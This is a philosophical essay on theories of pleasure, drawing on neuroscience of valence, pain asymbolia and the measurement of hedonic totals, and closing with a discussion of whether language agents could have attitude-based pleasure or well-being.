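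Other versions of the desire account have more trouble. A rat that enjoys sugar but won't cross the cage for it doesn't seem to meet Brandt's technical definition, which requires an inclination to bring the experience about. Sprigge's claim that expecting a pleasure tends by its nature to motivate people also looks less secure, although nobody knows exactly what such a rat expects.

The research also bears on Parfit's addict, who craves a drug that gives no pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes how repeated drug use can sensitise the dopamine system, making it respond more strongly. If dopamine produces wanting, this would explain why addicts crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. If it produced pleasure, addicts should come to enjoy their drugs more and get the same enjoyment from smaller doses, which nobody thinks happens. Real drugs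 often give some pleasure, unlike the one in Parfit's example, but his example is less far-fetched than it may have seemed.

### Looking for a common signal

Carruthers argued that valence is uniform, partly on the grounds that a single brain network seems to underlie it. Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Comparing the activity of whole regions hasn't helped much. Lindquist (2016) reviewed earlier studies and found that, at the level fMRI can measure, the same general set of regions serves both pleasant and unpleasant states. More recent studies therefore examine the fine pattern of activity within a region, to see whether a pattern that accompanies one kind of pleasure also appears with another.

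An influential early example is *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals* (2014), in which Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues showed 16 people 128 pictures and then gave them sweet, sour, salty, bitter and tasteless liquids. Participants rated how positive and how negative each picture and liquid was. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, a picture and a taste produced more similar patterns of activity the closer they were in pleasantness. In a region further back that helps people recognise objects, patterns also tracked the pleasantness of pictures and of tastes, but the patterns for pictures didn't match those for tastes.

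Chikazoe and colleagues then used other people's brain responses to the pictures to predict how pleasant one person found the tastes. They were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting in the other direction, from tastes to pictures, was right 54.6% of the time. Both results are statistically significant, but the effects are small. By comparison, they could tell which picture someone was looking at with 80% accuracy, using activity in the object-recognition region.

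Kragel and colleagues used much more data, training a statistical model on 28 studies with 494 participants in all. Ten of the studies involved pleasures (music, pictures of food, erotic images, money and social contact), and the rest involved pain, negative emotion or demanding mental tasks. They trained the model to identify a pattern of brain activity common to the pleasures and absent from the rest, then tested it on tasks that weren't in the training data. Given one scan of someone drinking a pleasant drink and one of someone drinking a neutral drink, the model scored the pleasant one higher about 80% of the time. It scored humorous cartoon captions higher than plain descriptions 82% of the time.

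The test with drinks had only 13 participants, and its result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model did worse with money, distinguishing large rewards from small ones and gains from losses with 68% accuracy in each case. Kragel and colleagues take this to show that the model detects pleasure and not just reward, since the money made little difference to how people felt. This is plausible, but it makes the model's failures hard to tell from its successes without an independent measure of how much people enjoyed winning. The tests also did not cover pleasures such as reading a detective story or being quietly satisfied with a league table.

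*Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one scale runs from pain to pleasure, as Moen's dimensionalism would suggest. The researchers delivered chocolate fluid and capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, into the mouths of 58 people, who continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant it was. A model of valence, trained on patterns in seven brain regions, also predicted the ratings of 62 new people, but the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.10. The correlation was 0.16 for a separate model of intensity, which ignored whether the feeling was good or bad. The two models relied on largely different parts of the same regions.

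A common pattern across the senses may appear because people imagine one sense while using another, as when someone who hears a scream pictures a frightened face. Lettieri, Handjaras and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract, modality-specific and experience-dependent coding of affect in the human brain*, addressed this by including people blind or deaf from birth. Participants watched or listened to a shortened version of *101 Dalmatians* in the scanner, and separate groups of viewers and listeners rated how pleasant each moment was. Activity in part of the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, tracked valence regardless of the sense involved. But because the ratings came from other people, they measure how pleasant the film's moments usually are, not how much a particular blind listener enjoyed them. The location also differs from the one Chikazoe and colleagues emphasised.

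Some studies find less in common. *Representations of modality specific affective processing* reports valence signals for pictures and for sounds, but none that held across both. Other studies find both shared and separate patterns. Savalia, Martin and colleagues (2025) scanned 53 young adults during four kinds of positive experience: winning money, watching social media clips, listening to music and recalling happy memories. *Neural representations and functional connections underlie distinct and shared positive affect*, which covers the same four kinds, reports some brain patterns that predicted good feeling across all four and others that did so for only one. Savalia and colleagues note that Ceko and Wager (2022) found a similar mixture for negative experiences.

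The mixture may exist even within a single sense, since *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* reports both separate and combined coding for good and bad smells. Overall, the evidence supports a modest common signal for pleasantness and additional signals specific to particular kinds of pleasure.

### Why a shared signal may not be a shared feeling

If future scanners found exactly the same pattern in Feldman's brain when he sunbathes and when he drinks cold beer, he could accept the finding and still deny that the two feel alike. Three taps on the shoulder and three dots on a screen might produce a common pattern that represents the number three, but that wouldn't mean seeing the dots feels anything like being tapped.

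On nearly every account, we would expect some common signal. It could reflect a hedonic tone, as Broad would say, the favouring that Heathwood describes, a representation of things as good, or a state with the content "more of this experience". In many of the studies, participants also knew they would have to rate everything on the same scale, so part of the common signal may come from preparing to give a rating. Lettieri and colleagues largely avoid this problem by taking the ratings from other people, but they therefore don't know what the people in the scanner felt.

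A shared signal would give Bramble's theory some of the independent support that Broi found it lacked. Bramble would still have to show that people *feel* the signal, since much of what the brain does is not part of anyone's experience.

The signals specific to one kind of pleasure are similarly ambiguous. They might reflect several hedonic tones, as Labukt's view allows, or several kinds of valence, as Walicki's does. Or they might be early steps in working out how pleasant a picture or a taste is, before the brain combines the results. Kragel and colleagues warn that their model doesn't show pleasure to be undifferentiated, because they designed it to pick out what pleasures share. Failing to find a common signal also wouldn't prove that there is no common feeling, since each point in an fMRI image averages over a huge number of neurons. *Pleasure* allows that new science could show that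 the word "pleasure" doesn't name a single kind of thing, but these studies don't come close to showing that.

### Pain that people don't mind

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones anywhere on her body but hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. She "never pulls her arm back energetically or with strength", according to the passage quoted in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*. Patients with her condition, which became known as pain asymbolia, say they feel pain but that it doesn't matter to them. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases, although *Pain asymbolia* suggests it may be more common than doctors assume.

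The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that the damage disconnects areas that register bodily sensations from areas involved in emotion. He thought damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, could do this. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues seemed to confirm his proposal with six stroke patients who recognised pain but showed little or no emotional response to it.

However, *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the strokes often damaged neighbouring areas too, and that no later study had replicated the finding. The paper describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides but was still emotionally aware of pain. This case is hard to reconcile with any simple map of where unpleasantness happens in the brain, including the common view, which *Pain Perception and Modulation*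 repeats, that damage to the anterior cingulate reduces the emotional side of pain but spares the sensation.

The patients' reports are also hard to interpret. Schilder and Stengel's patient had sensory aphasia, which impairs the understanding of speech, so it is hard to know what she would have meant by calling something painful. Philosophers often discuss asymbolia alongside reports from people who take morphine and say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. These people can usually describe their experience better, and can compare it with how they felt before taking the drug. But morphine may also dull the sensation or make people feel pleasantly drowsy, so someone who doesn't mind a pain after taking it may have a weaker pain, or the same pain along with a pleasant feeling.

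If we take the reports at face value, a felt-quality theorist can say that pain has a sensory quality, such as stabbing or burning, and usually a negative hedonic tone as well. Asymbolia removes the tone and leaves the sensory quality. This rules out the felt-quality view that the stabbing quality is itself the unpleasantness. Rachels was right that a jammed finger feels like one thing, but an experience that feels like one thing can still have features that vary separately, as a trumpet note can get quieter while keeping its pitch.

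Attitude theorists will say that the patients have the same sensation as anyone else but have lost their aversion to it. The cases favour their theory only if nothing else is missing. Kahane's point about lobotomy patients applies here too, since a patient who has lost the dislike may well have lost a feeling with it. It would help to know whether recovered patients say the pain had felt different or only that they hadn't cared about it, but even a clear answer would depend on their memory and on what they meant by "different".

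Alternatively, the pain may still be unpleasant, but the patients have stopped caring about it. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that the patients feel detached from their pain, and that others have compared this to dissociation, in which people feel cut off from their own experiences. If this description is right, something can feel bad to people who aren't averse to it, which conflicts with both Heathwood's account and Pallies's necessitation account. But the description doesn't fit Schilder and Stengel's patient very well, because she apparently couldn't recognise anything unpleasant in the pain.

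Evaluativists can say that the patients' pain no longer represents the damage as bad, and imperativists can say that it no longer includes a command. But the six patients described in 1988 also failed to react properly to threatening gestures, and five of them ignored spoken threats. Threats don't hurt, so something missing from the experience of pain can't explain these failures. The patients also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

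This suggests that the patients may have lost a more general concern for their bodies along with the unpleasantness, as we would expect if Helm is right. It is better evidence for his account than the imagined terminal patient was against it, but it is far from decisive, because a stroke that damages several neighbouring areas could remove the concern and the unpleasantness independently, or people might stop guarding their bodies because injuries no longer feel bad.

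## How each account measures and adds up pleasure

In many of the brain-imaging studies, volunteers rated pictures and drinks on a single scale from bad to good. Doctors similarly ask patients to rate a pain from zero to five on the McGill Pain Questionnaire. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* observes that this request presumably doesn't baffle anyone. But accounts of pleasure differ on what such ratings measure.

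On the felt-quality account, one experience is more pleasant than another if the pleasant feeling is stronger. For Bramble, this means that the experience contains more of the distinctive feeling he posits, and for Kagan and Moen, that it lies further along the hedonic dimension. A stronger pleasant feeling needn't be more exciting, since an evening may become more pleasant as it gets calmer. On the desire account, the more pleasant experience is the one the person more strongly wants to be having at that moment for its own sake. On Feldman's account, it is the one the person takes more pleasure in, and he doesn't explain this degree in terms of desire or feeling. Evaluativists can say that the more pleasant experience represents something as better, and imperativists can say that it has a stronger command for more.

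These measures usually rise and fall together, so they are easy to confuse. Moen imagines someone who waits a month for a special French wine. Wanting the wine so badly will probably make it taste better, and Moen thinks the desire causes the extra pleasantness. A desire theorist would say that the wine is so pleasant because of how much the drinker wants the taste once it is in their mouth, and that the month of longing is irrelevant.

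It isn't obvious how to measure a desire's strength either. People often judge how much someone wants something by what they would give up for it. By that test, Lois's desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur is extremely strong, even though it is calm. A desire theorist therefore has to measure how strongly an experience attracts someone instead, which is harder to observe.

On Heathwood's reading, Bentham thought that only intensity and duration determine how good a pleasure is in itself. The other five items on Bentham's list concern such things as how likely the pleasure is and how many people it will reach. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most or all desire theorists agree that satisfying a stronger desire benefits a person more, but they disagree about whether it matters how long the person has had the desire.

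Whether duration counts makes a large difference to the value of quiet, lasting satisfactions. Suppose a fan is mildly pleased for a month that their team won. If duration counts, hundreds of hours of mild pleasure could outweigh every good meal the fan has that month. If it doesn't, an hour's massage is worth no more than a minute's. Feldman could limit the total by counting only the times when the fan is thinking about the win, but he doesn't require people to think consciously about what pleases them.

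### One scale or several

Ranking pleasures isn't enough to add them up. Moen points out that it makes sense to call eating bread less pleasant than eating cookies but more pleasant than eating flour. But we can't work out from that ranking whether eating one cookie gives as much pleasure as eating three slices of bread, and a hedonist needs to know this kind of thing to total the pleasure in someone's afternoon. The hedonist must also be able to weigh pleasures against unpleasant experiences. As Heathwood puts it, maximising the balance of pleasure over pain makes sense only if, for example, today's pleasure can be as pleasant as yesterday's pain was painful.

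Heathwood thinks the desire account makes such comparisons possible. Wanting to be having a sensation and wanting not to be having it are the same attitude towards opposite things, so we can compare their strengths. This explains how a pleasure could balance a pain, but it doesn't supply units. Someone may want the taste of coffee more than the taste of tea even if there is no fact about how many times more. Economists get units of a sort from people's choices between gambles, but those choices reveal what people are disposed to pursue, which, as Lois shows, can differ from what attracts them.

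Moen grants that attraction and repulsion come in degrees, and so could provide a common scale. He objects that this is "the solution to the wrong problem", because it shows only that our *responses* to pleasures are comparable. This objection is fair if pleasantness is distinct from the response, but desire theorists deny that it is. Moen instead places pleasures and pains on a hedonic dimension. Any dimension allows for more and less, so they share one scale however much they differ in other ways.

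Moen is unsure what separates an experience at the zero point from one that isn't on the scale, but this doesn't affect a total, since neither would add anything. The lack of units is a problem for totals, and Moen shares it with Heathwood. Even if experiences have places on a dimension, the distance from the first slice to the fourth may not be a definite multiple of the distance from the fourth to the fifth.

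Felt-quality theorists who give up on a common dimension have a more basic problem. Alwood (2017) argues in *How Pleasures Make Life Better* that by conceding that pleasures feel different, these theorists implicitly recognise several kinds of pleasure, each of which makes life better independently of the others. Alwood concludes that they can no longer consistently be hedonists, and asks how anyone could measure pleasures of different kinds.

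The difficulty affects psychology as well. In 1999 Daniel Kahneman proposed measuring happiness by giving each moment a single value for how good or bad it is and adding up these values over time. He admitted that one value per moment was an oversimplification, though perhaps a tolerable one. But suppose joy and tranquillity are both pleasant because of how they feel, and they feel pleasant in different ways. One moment may contain a lot of joy and a little tranquillity, and another the reverse. Asking which is more pleasant is then like asking whether a tall, light person is bigger than a short, heavy one. If one moment has more of both, it is more pleasant. Otherwise we need to know how much joy is equivalent to a given amount of tranquillity, and nothing about how they feel seems to determine that.

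If this is right, there is nothing for Kahneman's number to measure. People could say how good they feel overall, but they might be reporting whichever feeling was most noticeable. Labukt could weigh the different tones against each other by how good they are, since he thinks they are alike in being good. The number would then measure how good the moment was, but a hedonist couldn't explain that it was good *because* it was so pleasant.

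The argument works only against people who accept that there are several ways of feeling good. Moen doesn't accept this, and the number needn't matter to an attitude theorist. Kahneman himself sometimes described the value of a moment as the strength of a person's disposition to continue or interrupt the experience. This is close to Brandt's version of the desire account, and people can be disposed to continue both joy and tranquillity. Like Brandt's version, it has trouble with pleasures that nobody wants to prolong. And if being attracted to things also comes in several kinds, such as enthusiasm and yearning, attitude theorists will need a way to weigh those kinds against each other too.

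### An invented afternoon

An invented example shows how far the totals can differ. It assumes that feelings and attitudes have amounts and that the units are comparable, despite the doubts raised in the last few paragraphs. It also assumes that each episode lasts equally long.

Nadia has a cold drink, which feels very good, though she only mildly wants to be tasting it. She solves a puzzle, which feels less good, but she very much wants to be having that experience for its own sake. Her shoulders have a tension all afternoon that feels bad, but she doesn't notice it and has no attitude towards it. She is also pleased that her team won, without feeling anything.

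| Episode | Feeling | Attitude | Felt-quality account | Desire account of sensory pleasure | Feldman's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold drink | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Solving the puzzle | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Unnoticed tension | −4 | none | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleased that the team won | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **5** | **11** | **16** |

The desire column follows Heathwood's definition of sensory pleasure. It leaves out the win because being pleased about the win isn't a sensation, and it includes the puzzle only if we treat the experience of solving it as a sensation, which is a generous reading. For the last column, we assume that Nadia takes pleasure in each thing as much as she wants it. That column counts her pleasure *in* tasting the drink and doesn't count the taste separately.

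The units in each column are arbitrary. Doubling every number in the attitude column would turn 16 into 32 without changing anything about Nadia's afternoon, so the totals don't show that her afternoon was three times as good on Feldman's account as on the felt-quality account. But changing the units wouldn't change the rankings, and the felt-quality account ranks the drink above the puzzle, while both attitude accounts rank the puzzle above the drink. If Nadia could repeat only one of them, a friend who wanted to give her the greater pleasure would need to know which account was true.

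If a massage removed the tension without Nadia noticing, the felt-quality total would rise from 5 to 9 and the other totals would stay the same. If she had never heard about the match, only Feldman's total would fall, from 16 to 11. Heathwood might reply that Nadia must be weakly aware of the tension and averse to it, but that would make her slightly different from the person in the example.

Hybrid accounts need a rule for combining the two columns. The simplest one requires both a pleasant feeling and a desire for the experience, so only the drink and the puzzle are pleasures. If the feeling sets the amount, they total 9, and the drink is the greater pleasure. If the desire sets it, they total 11, and the puzzle is the greater. If an experience is only as pleasant as the weaker of the two, each counts for 3. Requiring both feeling and attitude doesn't settle which of these measures is right.

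Some philosophers would also adjust the numbers. John Stuart Mill held that intellectual pleasures are worth more in themselves than sensory ones of equal intensity and duration. A felt-quality theorist who agrees could rank the puzzle above the drink by giving each unit of intellectual pleasure more than twice the weight of a unit of sensory pleasure. Feldman has offered versions of his theory on which the value of a pleasure also depends on whether what pleases the person is true, or deserves to have pleasure taken in it. If Nadia has misheard the score, her pleasure in the win still counts for 5 on the simple version, but for less on a version that gives more weight to pleasure in truths. Heathwood notes that critics question whether such theories, including Mill's, are still forms of hedonism. The critics have a point, because these theories allow two pleasures of equal intensity and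 duration to differ in value, which means that value depends on something besides the amount of pleasure.

### Hedonism as a form of desire theory

Heathwood's account of sensory pleasure gives a lower total than Feldman's only because it doesn't cover the win. If we add his analysis of being pleased, which he takes to be a desire together with a belief, his total is also 16. Heathwood's paper on the subject gives a reason to expect such agreement, since it argues that the best form of hedonism and the best form of its traditional rival, the desire theory of well-being, are the same theory.

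The simplest desire theory says that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Heathwood restricts it to what they want for its own sake, and then considers someone who has always wanted rock and roll at their fiftieth birthday party but comes to prefer easy listening a week before. Playing rock and roll wouldn't benefit this person, so he counts only desires that people have at the time. Next he considers Kagan's enthusiast for prime numbers, who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. If it is, this seems to do the enthusiast no good. Heathwood concludes that people benefit only if they *believe* they are getting what they want. His final theory is roughly this:

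It is good for people to want something to be true for its own sake while believing that it is true, and bad for them to want it while believing that it is false. The amount of good or bad equals the strength of the desire, and the value of a life is the total good minus the total bad.

He then looks for the best form of hedonism. He rejects the kind that counts only a special sensation of pleasure, partly because someone who wants peace and quiet, and gets it, can be very well off without any such sensation. The best form counts attitudes, as Feldman's does:

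Being pleased about something for its own sake is good for a person, and being pained by something for its own sake is bad for them. The amount of good or bad equals the intensity of the attitude, and the value of a life is the sum of these amounts.

The two theories match once we accept Heathwood's analysis of being pleased. They also match on what is bad. To be pained that it is raining is to want it not to be raining while believing that it is, which is exactly what the desire theory counts as bad. Heathwood offers his analysis as an account of what being pleased *is*, so on his view the totals always agree because the two theories are the same theory in different words. He also suggests that the strength of the belief might count, in which case Nadia would get less from the win if she were only fairly sure of the score.

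Moen finds it odd that hedonism and the desire theory would be identical, because people can get what they want without pleasure, or have a pleasant surprise before they have time to want anything. This objection counts against identifying hedonism with the simplest desire theory, which Heathwood also rejects. Heathwood's own version handles both cases, like those of the cereal and the massage, by counting only the desires people have at the time.

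Lois is a more awkward case, because the two formulas give different totals for the same morning. She wants not to be eaten and believes that she won't be, so the desire theory counts this as good for her, and as very good if the strength of her desire is measured by what she would choose. Feldman's hedonism gives it no value, because she isn't pleased. Heathwood can make the totals agree by counting only genuine attraction, but this risks circularity.

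Feldman would accept the hedonist formula without the analysis, since he thinks being pleased is a basic attitude. Heathwood argues that it can't be basic, because nobody can be pleased about something without believing it, and Hume's dictum rules out such necessary connections between distinct attitudes. If belief is part of being pleased, the connection is explained in the same way as the one between being a bachelor and being male. Pallies's necessitation account rejects Hume's dictum. Even if the dictum is true, this would establish only that belief is one part of being pleased, and the other part could be a feeling instead of a desire.

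Many desire theorists will also think that Heathwood's version gives up what they liked about their view, since it allows thoroughly deceived people to have excellent lives as long as they believe they have what they want. He replies that anyone who dislikes this can change hedonism and the desire theory in the same way, by giving more weight to pleasures and satisfactions that are based on the truth. This change deals with deception, but not with benefits and harms that people never learn about. James Griffin thought that someone cheated out of an inheritance they never expected is worse off, even if they never find out. A desire theorist can agree, but a hedonist can't, however much weight they give to truth, because people can't be pained by a loss they never hear of.

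So Heathwood has found one theory that both camps could adopt, but many members of both would reject it. Hedonists who think pleasure is a feeling would reject it too, because on their view the unnoticed tension in Nadia's shoulders is bad for her even if it frustrates no desire.

### A being with attitudes but no feelings

The last row of the table raises the question of whether something could have only pleasures like Nadia's satisfaction with the win. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider this possibility for "language agents", programs that combine a language model with written records of the agent's observations, goals and plans. In their main example, from 2023, an agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. They argue that, on most theories of belief and desire,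 agents like this have both.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see little reason to think that these agents have anything like Bramble's distinctive feeling or Kagan's hedonic dimension, so the agents probably have no pleasure on the felt-quality account, though they might on attitude accounts. Sensory pleasure would still require sensations, or perhaps representations that the agent wants to have, but being pleased that something is so requires neither. An agent that wants a party to take place and believes that it is taking place would score zero for felt quality and for sensory pleasure, but could have a positive score on Feldman's account. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that being pleased in this way is enough for well-being on some versions of hedonism.

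A later study, also called *AI Wellbeing*, measures what language models treat as good and bad for them and finds a zero point between the two. A felt-quality theorist could accept those measurements and still ask whether anything feels good to the models.

The case for the party-planning agent depends on what kind of desire it has. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent may count as genuinely attracted to an action if its disposition to act comes from reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, rather than from something like addiction. But this doesn't capture Heathwood's distinction, because Gosling's man, who goes with a sinking heart to visit a depressed acquaintance, may have reasoned well in deciding to go, and the visit still doesn't attract him. If attraction involves the "pleasure or gusto" that Heathwood mentions, we can't infer it from good planning.

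*Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* replies that the leading versions of hedonism and its rivals don't imply that existing systems have well-being. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit grants for the sake of argument that such a system could have desires, but denies that satisfying them would benefit it. He points out that a plant can be healthy without there being any subject for whom its health is good.

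Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then give it one constant, mild feeling of pleasure. They think adding this feeling makes no difference to whether the being benefits from getting what it wants, and they take that as a reason to doubt that well-being requires consciousness. Veit thinks the feeling does mean the being's life can go well, but that satisfying its desires still doesn't benefit it, because their satisfaction has no connection with the feeling. He thinks we would judge it better off if it felt satisfaction when it got what it wanted. This is a judgement about well-being, but a hybrid theorist could say something very similar about pleasure, because the being has both a pleasant feeling and satisfied desires, yet seems to enjoy nothing it does.
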